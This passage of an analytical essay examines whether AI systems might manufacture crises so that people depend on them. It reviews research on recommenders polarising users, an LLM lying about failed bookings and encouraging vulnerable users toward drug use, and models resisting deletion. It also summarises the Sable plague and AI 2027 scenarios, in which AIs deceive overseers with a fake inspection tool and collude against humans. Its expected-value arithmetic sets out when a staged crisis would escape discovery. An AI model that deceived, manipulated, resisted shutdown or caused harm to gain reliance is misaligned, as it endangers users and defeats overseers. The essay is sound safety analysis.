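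Suppose instead that the score is the number of hours the network works. The outage still lies between the decision and the score, so the diagram still allows an incentive to control outages, but the agent would now gain by preventing them. The criterion doesn't show the direction of an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't compare the strengths of incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram has to know what causes what. In a real hospital, that person would have to know that staff opinion affects renewals before drawing the arrow from one to the other.

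One example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks, so the system may gain by stirring up strong emotions if these make the clicks easier to predict. One proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would earn it no extra reward.

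Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out a drawback of this remedy. If someone develops an interest in politics on their own, a system that relies on a fixed model of their old tastes will keep withholding political articles. But if the model is updated from their clicks, the system can again be rewarded for changing their tastes, which the remedy was meant to prevent.

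A diagram can show which behavior might be rewarded, but a particular agent may behave as it does for other reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which depends on whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, from an intention, which depends on why the agent chose its policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans make a related distinction between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. They compare the policy a system has learned with the one that the same training would have produced if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies differ, the system is exploiting its influence on users.

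A supplier could use the same comparison to apply the third part of the three-part test. It could train one hospital agent in simulated networks where the hospital calls on the agent after every outage, and another in networks where human staff make all the repairs. If only the first learned to cause outages, the hospital's reliance on it would explain why.

### Early experiments with learners that change their surroundings

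Between 2020 and 2024, three teams trained systems in settings where a system could earn more reward by changing its users or surroundings. All three teams used simulations, and their systems were far weaker than those of 2026, so the results are mainly evidence about what training can produce.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether short-sighted training is a reliable protection. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will later meet. In one test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current turn but loses a full point on the next, so constant defection averages minus half a point a turn and constant cooperation averages zero. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it means giving up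 reward now to set up a better situation later. Under ordinary training for immediate reward only, the learners nearly always defected.

The team then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations of learners now often cooperated. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but the outer loop copied those that happened to cooperate because they had higher scores when it compared them. A supplier does something similar if it keeps the versions of an agent whose contracts hospitals renew. This kind of selection can favour behaviour that no version's own training rewards, though with one round a year it would work much more slowly than in the experiment.

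Even without the outer loop, training a system to value only immediate rewards sometimes failed to make it act that way. In three of five runs, systems trained with a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, despite a discount factor of zero, which gives future rewards no weight. A learner that tends to repeat its last move mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher anyway, so cooperation looks more profitable than it is.

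Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, in which an article increases readers' interest in its topic and readers who dislike what they see visit less. Over 20 trials, adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, and readers' interests shifted faster and further. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can benefit in this way. To prevent the effect, the team rotated learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

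Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a system that looked ahead. It recommended 30 articles to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. The researchers built in a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that articles from the opposing side strengthen partisan users' preference for their own side. One of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two types.

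For left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left centrists alone, since the built-in rule had no effect on them.

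The system loses about 0.3 of a click, on average, each time it shows the strong-left user a right-wing article. Over seven or eight articles it loses a little over two clicks, which it recovers if the chance of a click in the second half rises by about 15 percentage points. The simulation allowed a rise of up to 35 points. A much simpler policy, which recommended sources at random for ten turns and then stuck with the most successful one, got about as many clicks. Yet the system learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it.

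This is a clear case of a learner accepting a loss now for a gain that depends on changing a person. But the learner changed what people wanted without giving them a problem or offering relief, so the case doesn't meet the three-part test. The researchers also created the opportunity themselves, and it is uncertain how often real users present a similar one.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users gave poor ratings if it mentioned an error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example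 by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other settings, it learned to play down the risks of harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views.

The most worrying result came from conversations modelled on therapy. The researchers set up only 2 per cent of the simulated users to reward encouragement of things such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had generated these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the text did not describe them as gullible. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

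Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour.

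The talk of bad weather came closest in these experiments to exaggerating a problem, but it hid a failure and left the user with less reason to need the chatbot. None of the four settings rewarded the chatbot when a user returned, so they didn't test for racketeering. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, they found no significant rise in harm. They blamed unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, but their data don't show that.

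The simulated ratings are another weakness, although the real thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined suggest that users can also reward the wrong behavior. How deployed chatbots behave also depends on the rest of their training.

### A system that is unsure what its user wants

Critch and Russell respond to their own concern about racketeering. The incentive to make trouble exists because the system's goal is a score such as engagement. In what researchers call an assistance game, the system's goal is instead to satisfy the user's preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns about from what the user does. Deceiving the user would be a poor strategy in this game because it would spoil the system's information about its goal. Racketeering would also be a poor strategy, because creating a problem the user doesn't want would make the user's preferences less satisfied.

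The uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask before acting. Suppose the hospital agent is considering restarting a healthy server at night as a precaution. The restart is worth 2 to the hospital if nobody is using the server and −10 if the pharmacy is, and the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. Restarting without asking has an expected value of −4. Asking first and restarting only if the staff agree has an expected value of +1, provided that asking has no downside. An agent scored on how many repairs it makes lacks this reason to ask, since a restart that disrupts the pharmacy may earn it a point.

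Developers have to build a system deliberately to act on what the user prefers, and training it on clicks, repairs or thumbs-up ratings does not do that. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were a long way from understanding people well enough to avoid unwanted side effects in general. Language models presumably understand people better than those systems did, but developers still have to train them to act on the user's preferences.

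Critch and Russell also warn that an assistance game can go wrong if the designers set its parameters badly. The system needs an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. If the designers assume that staff call on the agent because its help makes them better off, the agent will count every call during an outage as evidence that things are going well. It would then treat being needed as being useful, much as the makers of the email assistant did.

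The system's incentives also depend on whose preferences it serves. The supplier wants the contract renewed and the hospital wants a trouble-free network, so an agent that serves both may have some reason to keep the hospital a little worried. Critch and Russell think a full account would need to include at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society.

Changed preferences are as hard a problem here as they were for the endorsement rule. After several years with the Cynical Email Helper, its users are anxious and their friends take offence easily, so the users may sincerely want cautious advice about every message. An assistant could serve their current preferences by continuing to give that advice, or their earlier ones by trying to wean them off it against their stated wishes. Assistance games in their simplest form don't settle which it should do.

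## Why a planning system might cause a crisis on purpose

The argument that a planning system might cause a crisis as a means to some goal it already has rests on four premises:

1. Staying in operation or gaining resources would serve the system's goals.
2. People control both, and grant them according to how much they think they need the system.
3. The system can raise that perceived need by causing a crisis.
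4. Causing a crisis would serve its goals better than anything else it could do.

If all four conditions hold for a system that picks its actions by comparing plans, it has a reason to cause a crisis. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether survival and resources are useful for so many goals. They have given less attention to whether causing a crisis would serve the system better than its other options, though that condition is probably harder to satisfy.

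### Are survival and resources useful for almost any goal?

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists them as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and gathering resources. He includes increasing people's reliance on a system among the ways it might seek power against its designers' wishes. He also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but the agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps because controlling them often decided who won.

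Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues more generally that agents have reason to survive. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leaves the world roughly as it would have been without the agent, or it can act. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, so an agent that cares only about results should nearly always prefer it, whatever results it cares about. This assumes that the agent gives up nothing else to survive, and Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs.

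An agent may still not pursue something that would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A hospital agent that valued patients' safety might likewise reject a staged outage.

Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Each room leads to further states, while shutdown leads only to itself. Every state has a value. Across all the ways of swapping those values among the states, entering a room is the best choice at least as often as shutting down is.

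Thorstad thinks this kind of counting proves too much. If shutdown were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem would imply that most agents tend to go there. A clever agent would presumably notice that Dreamland is hardly different from being switched off, and then the number of states would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Swapping values also reveals little about any particular agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street, and hates the idea of robbing her, is unlikely to rob her just because the opposite values are conceivable.

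Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to argue that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased toward certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the idea of instrumental goals, concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't enough to predict what a system will do.

These objections weaken the case that an AI would stage crises less than they weaken Thorstad's main target, the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Cutting off a pharmacy for ten minutes takes much less ambition. Carlsmith also observes that almost everyone seeks power when it takes little enough effort. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company.

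How far an AI system would go depends on how firmly training has given it other aims that weigh against causing harm. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But the refusal is weak evidence of how a model would act, because a system can also give the right answer because it has learned which answers people want to hear. Carlsmith discusses this possibility at length.

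The system's goals also have to extend far enough into the future, since a contract renewal may be months away. In a later essay, Carlsmith notes that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to acquire extra computing power, however useful it would be.

### Which "it" would benefit?

A renewed contract helps the agent only if the renewal preserves whatever the agent cares about. The hospital's agent is a program running tonight, a file of weights that may also serve hundreds of other hospitals, and one version in a product line. If the hospital renews, the supplier gets the money but may still replace this version in the spring.

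Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's idea of what "I" refers to changes what it protects. They trained five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five definitions of "I": the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal, and its preferences. The dialogues stated what the self was and when it would end, but contained no wishes or value judgements. The researchers then described a maintainer's plan to end one of these things and asked the models whether to approve it.

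Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The equivalent increase was 52 points for models trained to identify with the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to other changes fell more often than it rose, so the training mostly redirected the models' protectiveness rather than increasing it overall. Models that identified with their weights approved a plan to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy 74 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when the replacement was an unrelated model. The models were choosing between written options in invented situations, and the researchers had trained the self-conceptions into them, so the results don't show what deployed agents identify with.

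The hospital agent's incentive might vary with what it identifies with. An agent that identifies with its running process gains nothing from a contract renewal next year, because the process will have ended long before then. One that identifies with its weights loses little when one hospital leaves, because the supplier still has the weights. The incentive is stronger for an agent that identifies with its model family, because the contract helps pay for successors. An agent could also be loyal to the supplier and have no concern for itself. If it caused outages to win the supplier more business, the problem would still be manufactured, because its aim would be to make the hospital more reliant.

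If the agent identifies with its goal, or cares about nothing else, its incentive to cause a crisis depends on how well its replacement would serve that goal. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes building systems that value their own operation only for what it adds to their goals, and notes that such a system would be nearly indifferent to its survival if something else could do the job. Suppose the agent would keep patient records available 99.9 per cent of the time and its replacement would manage 99.8 per cent. Renewing the agent would then add almost nine hours of availability over a year, so staging a ten-minute outage to secure renewal would still produce a net gain if nobody found out. Indifference to its own survival therefore doesn't remove the incentive unless the replacement is about as good, and Mao accepts that a system without self-interest could still deceive people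 for the sake of its goal.

### Would people give more to a system they need?

Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees with extraordinary intellectual abilities who will help people if the incentives are right, but who would take power for themselves in some circumstances. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could rapidly design a vaccine, people would face strong pressure to use them despite the danger. Carlsmith doesn't suppose that the chimpanzees started the pandemic, but a planning system might see that starting one would pressure people to rely on it.

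People also base their decisions on more than need. A hospital considers price, past performance and the law, and it may renew a contract out of habit. It can also need a system more while trusting it less. After a bad month of outages, the staff might be unable to cope without the agent but still insist on approving everything it does. The hospital would then renew the agent's contract but reduce its permissions, which would be a poor result for the agent if its goal was to have more of them.

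The hospital decides whether to renew the contract, the supplier decides which version of the system to run and how much computing power it gets, and a government may decide whether agents can manage hospital networks at all. An outage in one hospital would probably affect only the hospital's decision. To gain much more than a renewal, the system would need a crisis that influenced the supplier or the government, which would be harder to cause and to hide.

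The premise is most plausible in an emergency, when delay is harmful and there are few alternatives. It matters less if a system can get what it wants without asking. For example, an agent that can steal money and rent its own computers does not need to persuade the hospital that it is indispensable.

### Can the system create the need?

To make people depend on it, the agent has to cause a problem it can solve, limit the harm until it does, and be the one people call for help. If it corrupts a hospital's patient records and can't restore them, the hospital will look for someone who can. If a human engineer or a rival product can fix the problem just as quickly, the hospital has as much reason to rely on them.

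Timing also matters, because a repair in June may count for little when the hospital discusses the contract in November. And people have to give the system credit for the repair. If nobody notices it, they won't feel they need the system any more than before, but a fault large enough for its repair to impress them may also make them ask how it happened.

Carlsmith warns against assuming that a capable system can do all of this. A system that is better than people at some tasks may still be far from able to do everything that is physically possible, and it would face human opposition, possibly aided by other AI systems. Exaggerating a fault in a report takes much less ability than controlling events. It is therefore more plausible that a system could make people think they need it more, but exaggeration also gives the system a safer option than causing a crisis.

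### When a crisis would pay

Carlsmith argues in the later essay that the right test is whether a plan to seek power beats the system's best alternative, not whether the system has some incentive to seek power. He identifies four things to weigh: how satisfied the system is with its best honest option, how much it values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how badly it wants to avoid failure.

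A simple formula can combine these. Let the result of carrying on honestly count as zero. *G* is the gain if the crisis works, *C* is what the system pays in any case, including any aversion it has to the harm, *L* is the loss if people find out, and *d* is the chance that they do. The expected value of the crisis is then

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* − *C*

This is above zero, and the crisis pays, only if

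*d* < (*G* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*)

If, for illustration, the gain is 10, the cost is 1 and the loss is 90, the threshold is 9/100, so causing the crisis is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 9 per cent. The loss is large because discovery could end the contract, lead the supplier to retrain the model and make other hospitals drop it.

Changing any of the numbers can change the result a great deal:

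- **Honest work would earn 6 of the 10 points anyway.** The crisis adds only 4, and discovery costs 96 because the system forfeits the 6 as well. The threshold falls to 3 per cent.
- **The system strongly dislikes endangering patients.** If this raises the cost to 10, the threshold is zero and no amount of secrecy makes the crisis worthwhile.
- **The supplier is about to retire the system.** If it has only 2 points left to lose, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

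Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and would have to live on the run if she did. Under the formula, stealing at those odds is worthwhile only if the money, spent in hiding, matters more to her than the consequences of being arrested plus twice her reluctance to lie and steal. Most people with a decent job would decide against it.

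The system also has to estimate the risk of discovery. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 30 per cent, it should use the average, 16 per cent, which is above the threshold in the original example. It might also suspect a test, since Carlsmith expects researchers to put a lot of effort into provoking bad behaviour in contained environments. If the system sees a 10 per cent chance that the hospital is a simulation in which somebody records everything it does, that chance alone puts the risk over the threshold.

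Causing repeated crises raises the system's risk of discovery. In the original example, one crisis with a 5 per cent risk of discovery has an expected value of 4. If the system causes ten crises that each independently carry this risk, the probability that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the ten crises together bring the same total gain of 10 at the same total cost, the series has a large negative expected value. Each crisis would need a risk below 1 per cent for the series to have a positive expected value.

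Given these numbers, a planner should prefer one crisis with lasting effects, such as an outage that persuades the hospital to hand over the whole network permanently, to many small ones. A trained habit would more likely produce small crises, because training rewards each repair separately. But a series could still be worth the risk to a planner if each crisis brought a fresh gain of 10. A large crisis also attracts more investigation. If a week without patient records brought in outside experts and raised the risk of discovery to 20 per cent, the single crisis would no longer be worth the risk.

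The same arithmetic applies to copies. Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same agent, and every copy reaches the same decision and causes one outage. If each copy has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that at least one hospital finds out is about 63 per cent, and that discovery would cast suspicion on every copy. A system that cares about its weights or its model family therefore has a strong reason not to cause the outage, but one that cares only about its own running process would ignore the danger to the other copies.

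### Other ways to stay in use

| Strategy | What the system could gain | How people might discover it | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest usefulness | Renewal and new tasks | Nothing to discover | Losing to a better or cheaper system |
| Exaggeration | More reliance until someone checks | Comparing reports with measurements | Some loss of trust |
| Concealing its aims and waiting | Permissions that grow with its record | Tests or monitoring that reveal its aims | Replacement before it acts |
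| Causing a crisis | A sudden rise in reliance | Tracing the cause | Shutdown and withdrawal elsewhere |
| Open seizure | Power that no longer depends on being needed | Seeing it happen | Everything, if it fails |

Being honestly useful is a strong alternative to causing a crisis, even for a system with bad aims. Carlsmith notes that such a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. An agent that repairs a hospital's network well will have fewer repairs to do later, but a satisfied hospital will probably find it other work. A system might also bargain openly. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions negotiation and sharing resources, but suggests that sufficiently capable systems might see little benefit in trading with people.

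Exaggerating a fault usually gains a system less than causing a crisis, but it is much easier to excuse, because a false alarm can pass for caution and leaves no unexplained change to the settings. If exaggeration gained 4 points when undiscovered, lost 6 when discovered and carried no other losses, the expected gain would be positive at any risk of discovery below 40 per cent. A planning system whose goal was to seem needed would therefore probably start by exaggerating faults.

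Waiting is safer still. 80,000 Hours describes "strategic patience", in which a system behaves well until it has a decisive advantage, and Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment because acting sooner isn't worth the risk. But a system has little time to wait if its supplier replaces its models every few months. A crisis is therefore most attractive to a system that expects to be replaced soon and has little to lose. Some experiments on self-preservation deliberately put models in this position.

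A system that openly seized control would no longer need people to depend on it. If complete control were worth 1,000 points, the attempt used up 100 and failure lost another 90, the attempt would be worthwhile even with an 80 per cent chance of failing. This is close to Tarsney's conclusion that arguments about power become more predictive when an agent has a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. He adds that in a world with many powerful actors, like the present one, seeking power carries great risks and closes off other desirable options. The figure of 1,000 also fits only an agent with a very ambitious goal. An agent that only wants one hospital's records to stay available would gain almost nothing from complete control.

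Manufacturing a crisis is the best option for only a fairly narrow range of systems. Such a system would be too weak to take control and wouldn't have time to earn it, but it could cause serious damage that nobody could trace and would have few scruples about doing so. Exaggerating a threat would also have to be not enough, perhaps because people check the system's reports carefully or won't give up control until they see an emergency.

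### What could spoil the plan

A system that wants people to need it could design a crisis to suit its own skills and time it for when its use is up for renewal. Natural problems may come at the wrong time or be ones that a competitor can solve. But natural problems are common, since hospital networks fail without sabotage and pandemics occur on their own. This is a good reason to expect few manufactured crises, at least from a system patient enough to wait.

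An agent can also prolong a problem more easily when problems are plentiful. If it notices that a hospital's storage system is about to fail and keeps quiet, it can rescue the hospital a week later without having broken anything. Whether the agent manufactured that problem depends on what would have happened without the agent. If the hospital had dismissed an engineer who would have spotted the fault, the agent's silence made the problem worse. If nobody else would have noticed the fault, the agent failed to help but did not make the problem worse.

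A crisis can also turn people against AI, even if they never discover who caused it. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. He notes that a few nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. The hospital might respond to a week of outages by keeping paper records and hiring two engineers.

The formula can include uncertainty about how people will react. Suppose an undetected crisis increases reliance only half the time and otherwise changes nothing. The average gain falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold falls from 9 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the hospital removes the agent in the other half of cases, at a loss of 10, the average gain is zero, and the crisis isn't worth causing even with no chance of discovery. A cautious planner would try to predict how people are likely to react,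 but past crises are an uncertain guide because the same fright can make people either hand over control or take it back.

Finally, the crisis may damage things the system needs. The hospital's agent needs electricity, working servers and a supplier that stays in business. If an outage harms patients and the lawsuits bankrupt the supplier, the agent has defeated its own purpose. A system that caused a national crisis would risk disrupting power stations and chip factories, which all need staff and can cost billions of dollars. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

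A disease wouldn't damage machines, which might make it attractive to a system like Sable, the fictional AI in a published scenario about an engineered plague. But the system would still need people healthy enough to keep the power on. That reason for restraint would weaken as robots took over more of the work, because a system that could maintain its own hardware would lose less by harming the people who maintain it now.

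## Two published scenarios: an engineered plague and an arms race

Two works published in 2025 tell detailed stories in which AI systems take control of the world, and in both, a system makes people depend on it along the way. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if a company built one in anything like today's conditions. The middle part of the book follows a fictional system called Sable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then much else. It has two endings, and humanity loses in the one called the race ending.

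Yudkowsky and Soares offer the details of their scenario as illustrations and predict only the ending, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, whose moves you can't predict even though you can predict that you will lose. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, aim for accuracy throughout. *AI 2027* sets out their best guess, which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also compare guessing the strategy of a system more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

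Neither story shows how probable its events are. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent, and guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would put it at 95 to 99 per cent.

### Sable's plague

In SuperSummary's account of the plot, a company called Galvanic builds Sable and rents it to large corporations. Copies of Sable steal the file containing its weights, get hold of about 2,000 processors, and run an unmonitored copy on them. They also secretly replace Sable-mini, the version Galvanic is about to release to the public, with one of Sable's own design. Over the following months they earn and steal money, befriend lonely people and sabotage rival AI companies. But Sable can't reach some military laboratories that keep their computers off outside networks, and one of those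 laboratories might build a competitor.

Sable could try to remove the competition by killing people, but it still needs them to run the power stations and chip factories. To weaken human control while preserving this industry, it decides on a virus that would let it choose whom to save. It then builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes such versions as "lobotomized so as to follow orders", as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling.

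The specialist designs a virus that feels like a cold and causes cancer about a month later. SuperSummary gives the number of cancers as twelve, while *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, mentions hundreds of rare ones. The review confirms that Sable releases the virus knowing that humanity will turn to it for the cure.

Existing drugs are scarce and treat only eight of the twelve cancers. Sable-mini can propose a cure for one patient after an hour spent analysing their genome, so people give it all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Within six months a tenth of humanity has died, and so many jobs are vacant that nobody resists automation anymore. A year later the cancers return, and factories start building humanoid robots to replace the workers who die.

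The plague therefore helps Sable in several ways. Processors running the search for cures can't train a rival, and the first wave kills a disproportionate number of AI researchers, who had attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus spread. The survivors have a reason to keep the data centres running, and Sable has some control over who survives.

This scenario clearly meets the three-part test. Sable causes the cancers, offers relief from them, and releases the virus partly so that people will rely on it. It mainly creates a problem, but it also weakens the alternatives by killing researchers and sabotaging companies. If Sable could cure the cancers for good but chooses not to, it also prolongs the problem.

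### What the plague has to achieve

The story only works if curing each patient of the deadly disease takes computing power and no other system can replace Sable in finding the cure. If doctors could treat the disease with a vaccine and a few months of factory work, people would depend on drug companies instead of Sable.

How long this would tie up the world's processors depends on how many each patient needs. Suppose eight billion people each need an hour of analysis and the world has ten million suitable processors. If each patient needs one processor, the job takes 800 hours, or about five weeks. If each needs a hundred, it takes about nine years. In the story, researchers halve the time per patient within a week, which would halve both figures. So to keep the processors occupied for long, Sable needs a cure that takes a lot of computing or a disease that comes back, and in the story the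 disease does come back.

The plan also works only if nobody traces the virus to Sable. In the story, the authorities instead arrest a researcher at a virology institute in San Francisco. He says he was trying to make a beneficial virus because his AI model had suggested it, but the logs show that the model repeatedly warned him against the plan. If investigators had blamed AI, people might have switched the processors off, though that would have been hard while millions of patients were waiting for treatment.

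The most demanding assumption is about biology. The virus has to spread easily, seem harmless at first, cause particular cancers after a delay, and leave enough people alive to run the economy. Sable also has to be able to cure the cancers, at least for a while. One participant in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an online debate about the book, objects that this kind of bioengineering might fail because there is too little data or computer simulations aren't accurate enough. Sable bribes researchers and funds laboratories abroad, so it can test its work outside simulations, but laboratory work takes time and leaves witnesses.

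Sable's plan also depends on keeping alive the people it makes ill, which may not be possible. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that superintelligent AI may not be able to solve cancer in the way AI companies describe. If she is right, Sable could make people ill but couldn't keep them alive. Frightened people might still give it the processors for a few months because it promised to help them. After that, Sable would face a collapsing economy and a public with no reason to go on trusting it.

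AI in Context, the video project that retold the story, removed some of the book's assumptions about how Sable thinks. In the book, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and can think as one mind across 200,000 processors. In the video, it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, which is closer to how current models work. AI in Context says more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. The changes make Sable's escape more believable, but the virus would be no easier to design.

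### How Yudkowsky and Soares answer

One objection to the story is that the world might be better defended by the time a system like Sable exists. Yudkowsky and Soares respond on the If Anyone Builds It website, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* Governments could require laboratories to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, they write, but a laboratory in another country might fill the order for a high enough price, and checking orders against a list of known viruses wouldn't catch a new one. Even if every laboratory were secure, they argue, a superintelligence would find another way. It could start a religion, buy robots and build a secret laboratory, or do something nobody can anticipate.

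This is a reasonable answer about a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one when it releases the virus. In the story it can't yet redesign its own mind without risking its goals, and it doesn't overcome this limit until three years after it first appears. A system with limits like this can run out of channels. The reply also changes the subject somewhat. It supports the claim that humanity would lose, but not the claim that an AI could engineer a need for itself, because starting a religion would not obviously lead people to hand over every processor in the world.

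Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book is full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes another critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. Its title points to a real difficulty. If Yudkowsky and Soares can replace any step that a critic finds implausible, then objecting to a step doesn't weaken their conclusion, but the step doesn't support it either.

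### An arms race that both sides wanted

*AI 2027* features two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Those in favor argue that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's instructions.

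Agent-5 gains most of its influence by being useful. It gives excellent advice, designs popular products and handles the bureaucracy, and by the end of 2027 many senior officials spend hours a day talking to it. Losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. They come to depend on it without anyone manufacturing a problem. Agent-5 also deceives people, for example by building a fake tool for inspecting its own reasoning. The tool gives accurate results in every test and then wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. This hides a problem that would make people rely on Agent-5 less if they knew about it.

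At this point Agent-5 considers something close to a manufactured crisis. The country is disrupted enough that Agent-5 could push it into chaos and use that as a pretext for a coup. It decides against this because people could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that Agent-5 cares far more about reliability than speed, since it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years and might lose everything in a failed coup. The break-even condition for causing a crisis also implies that a system with that much to lose would do better not to cause one.

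The lack of a crisis even helps Agent-5, because people remember warnings about AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes that never happened, and they take new warnings less seriously. A real crisis might have made the earlier warnings look right.

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, including drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that weapons able to resist them will be ready within a few months. The generals overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and Agent-5 spreads quickly through the armed forces and the arms industry. In Beijing, the Chinese systems make the same argument about the United States.

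### Is the Chinese threat real?

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether China was already building these weapons when Agent-5 first made its claim. The rivalry behind the claim is real in the story, where China has stolen the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes an arms race that leads both countries to cut corners on safety and automate over public objections. According to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the system uses the race "as an excuse" to get itself deployed more widely, which isn't difficult because people wanted to do it anyway.

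But Agent-5 doesn't tell its generals about its agreement with DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese system. Before either system talked to its generals about weapons, the two agreed to support each other against humans. Agent-5 therefore has much less reason than the generals to expect an attack run by DeepCent-2. The danger is still real because leaders in Beijing could order an attack themselves, but a general who knew about the agreement would see the main danger quite differently.

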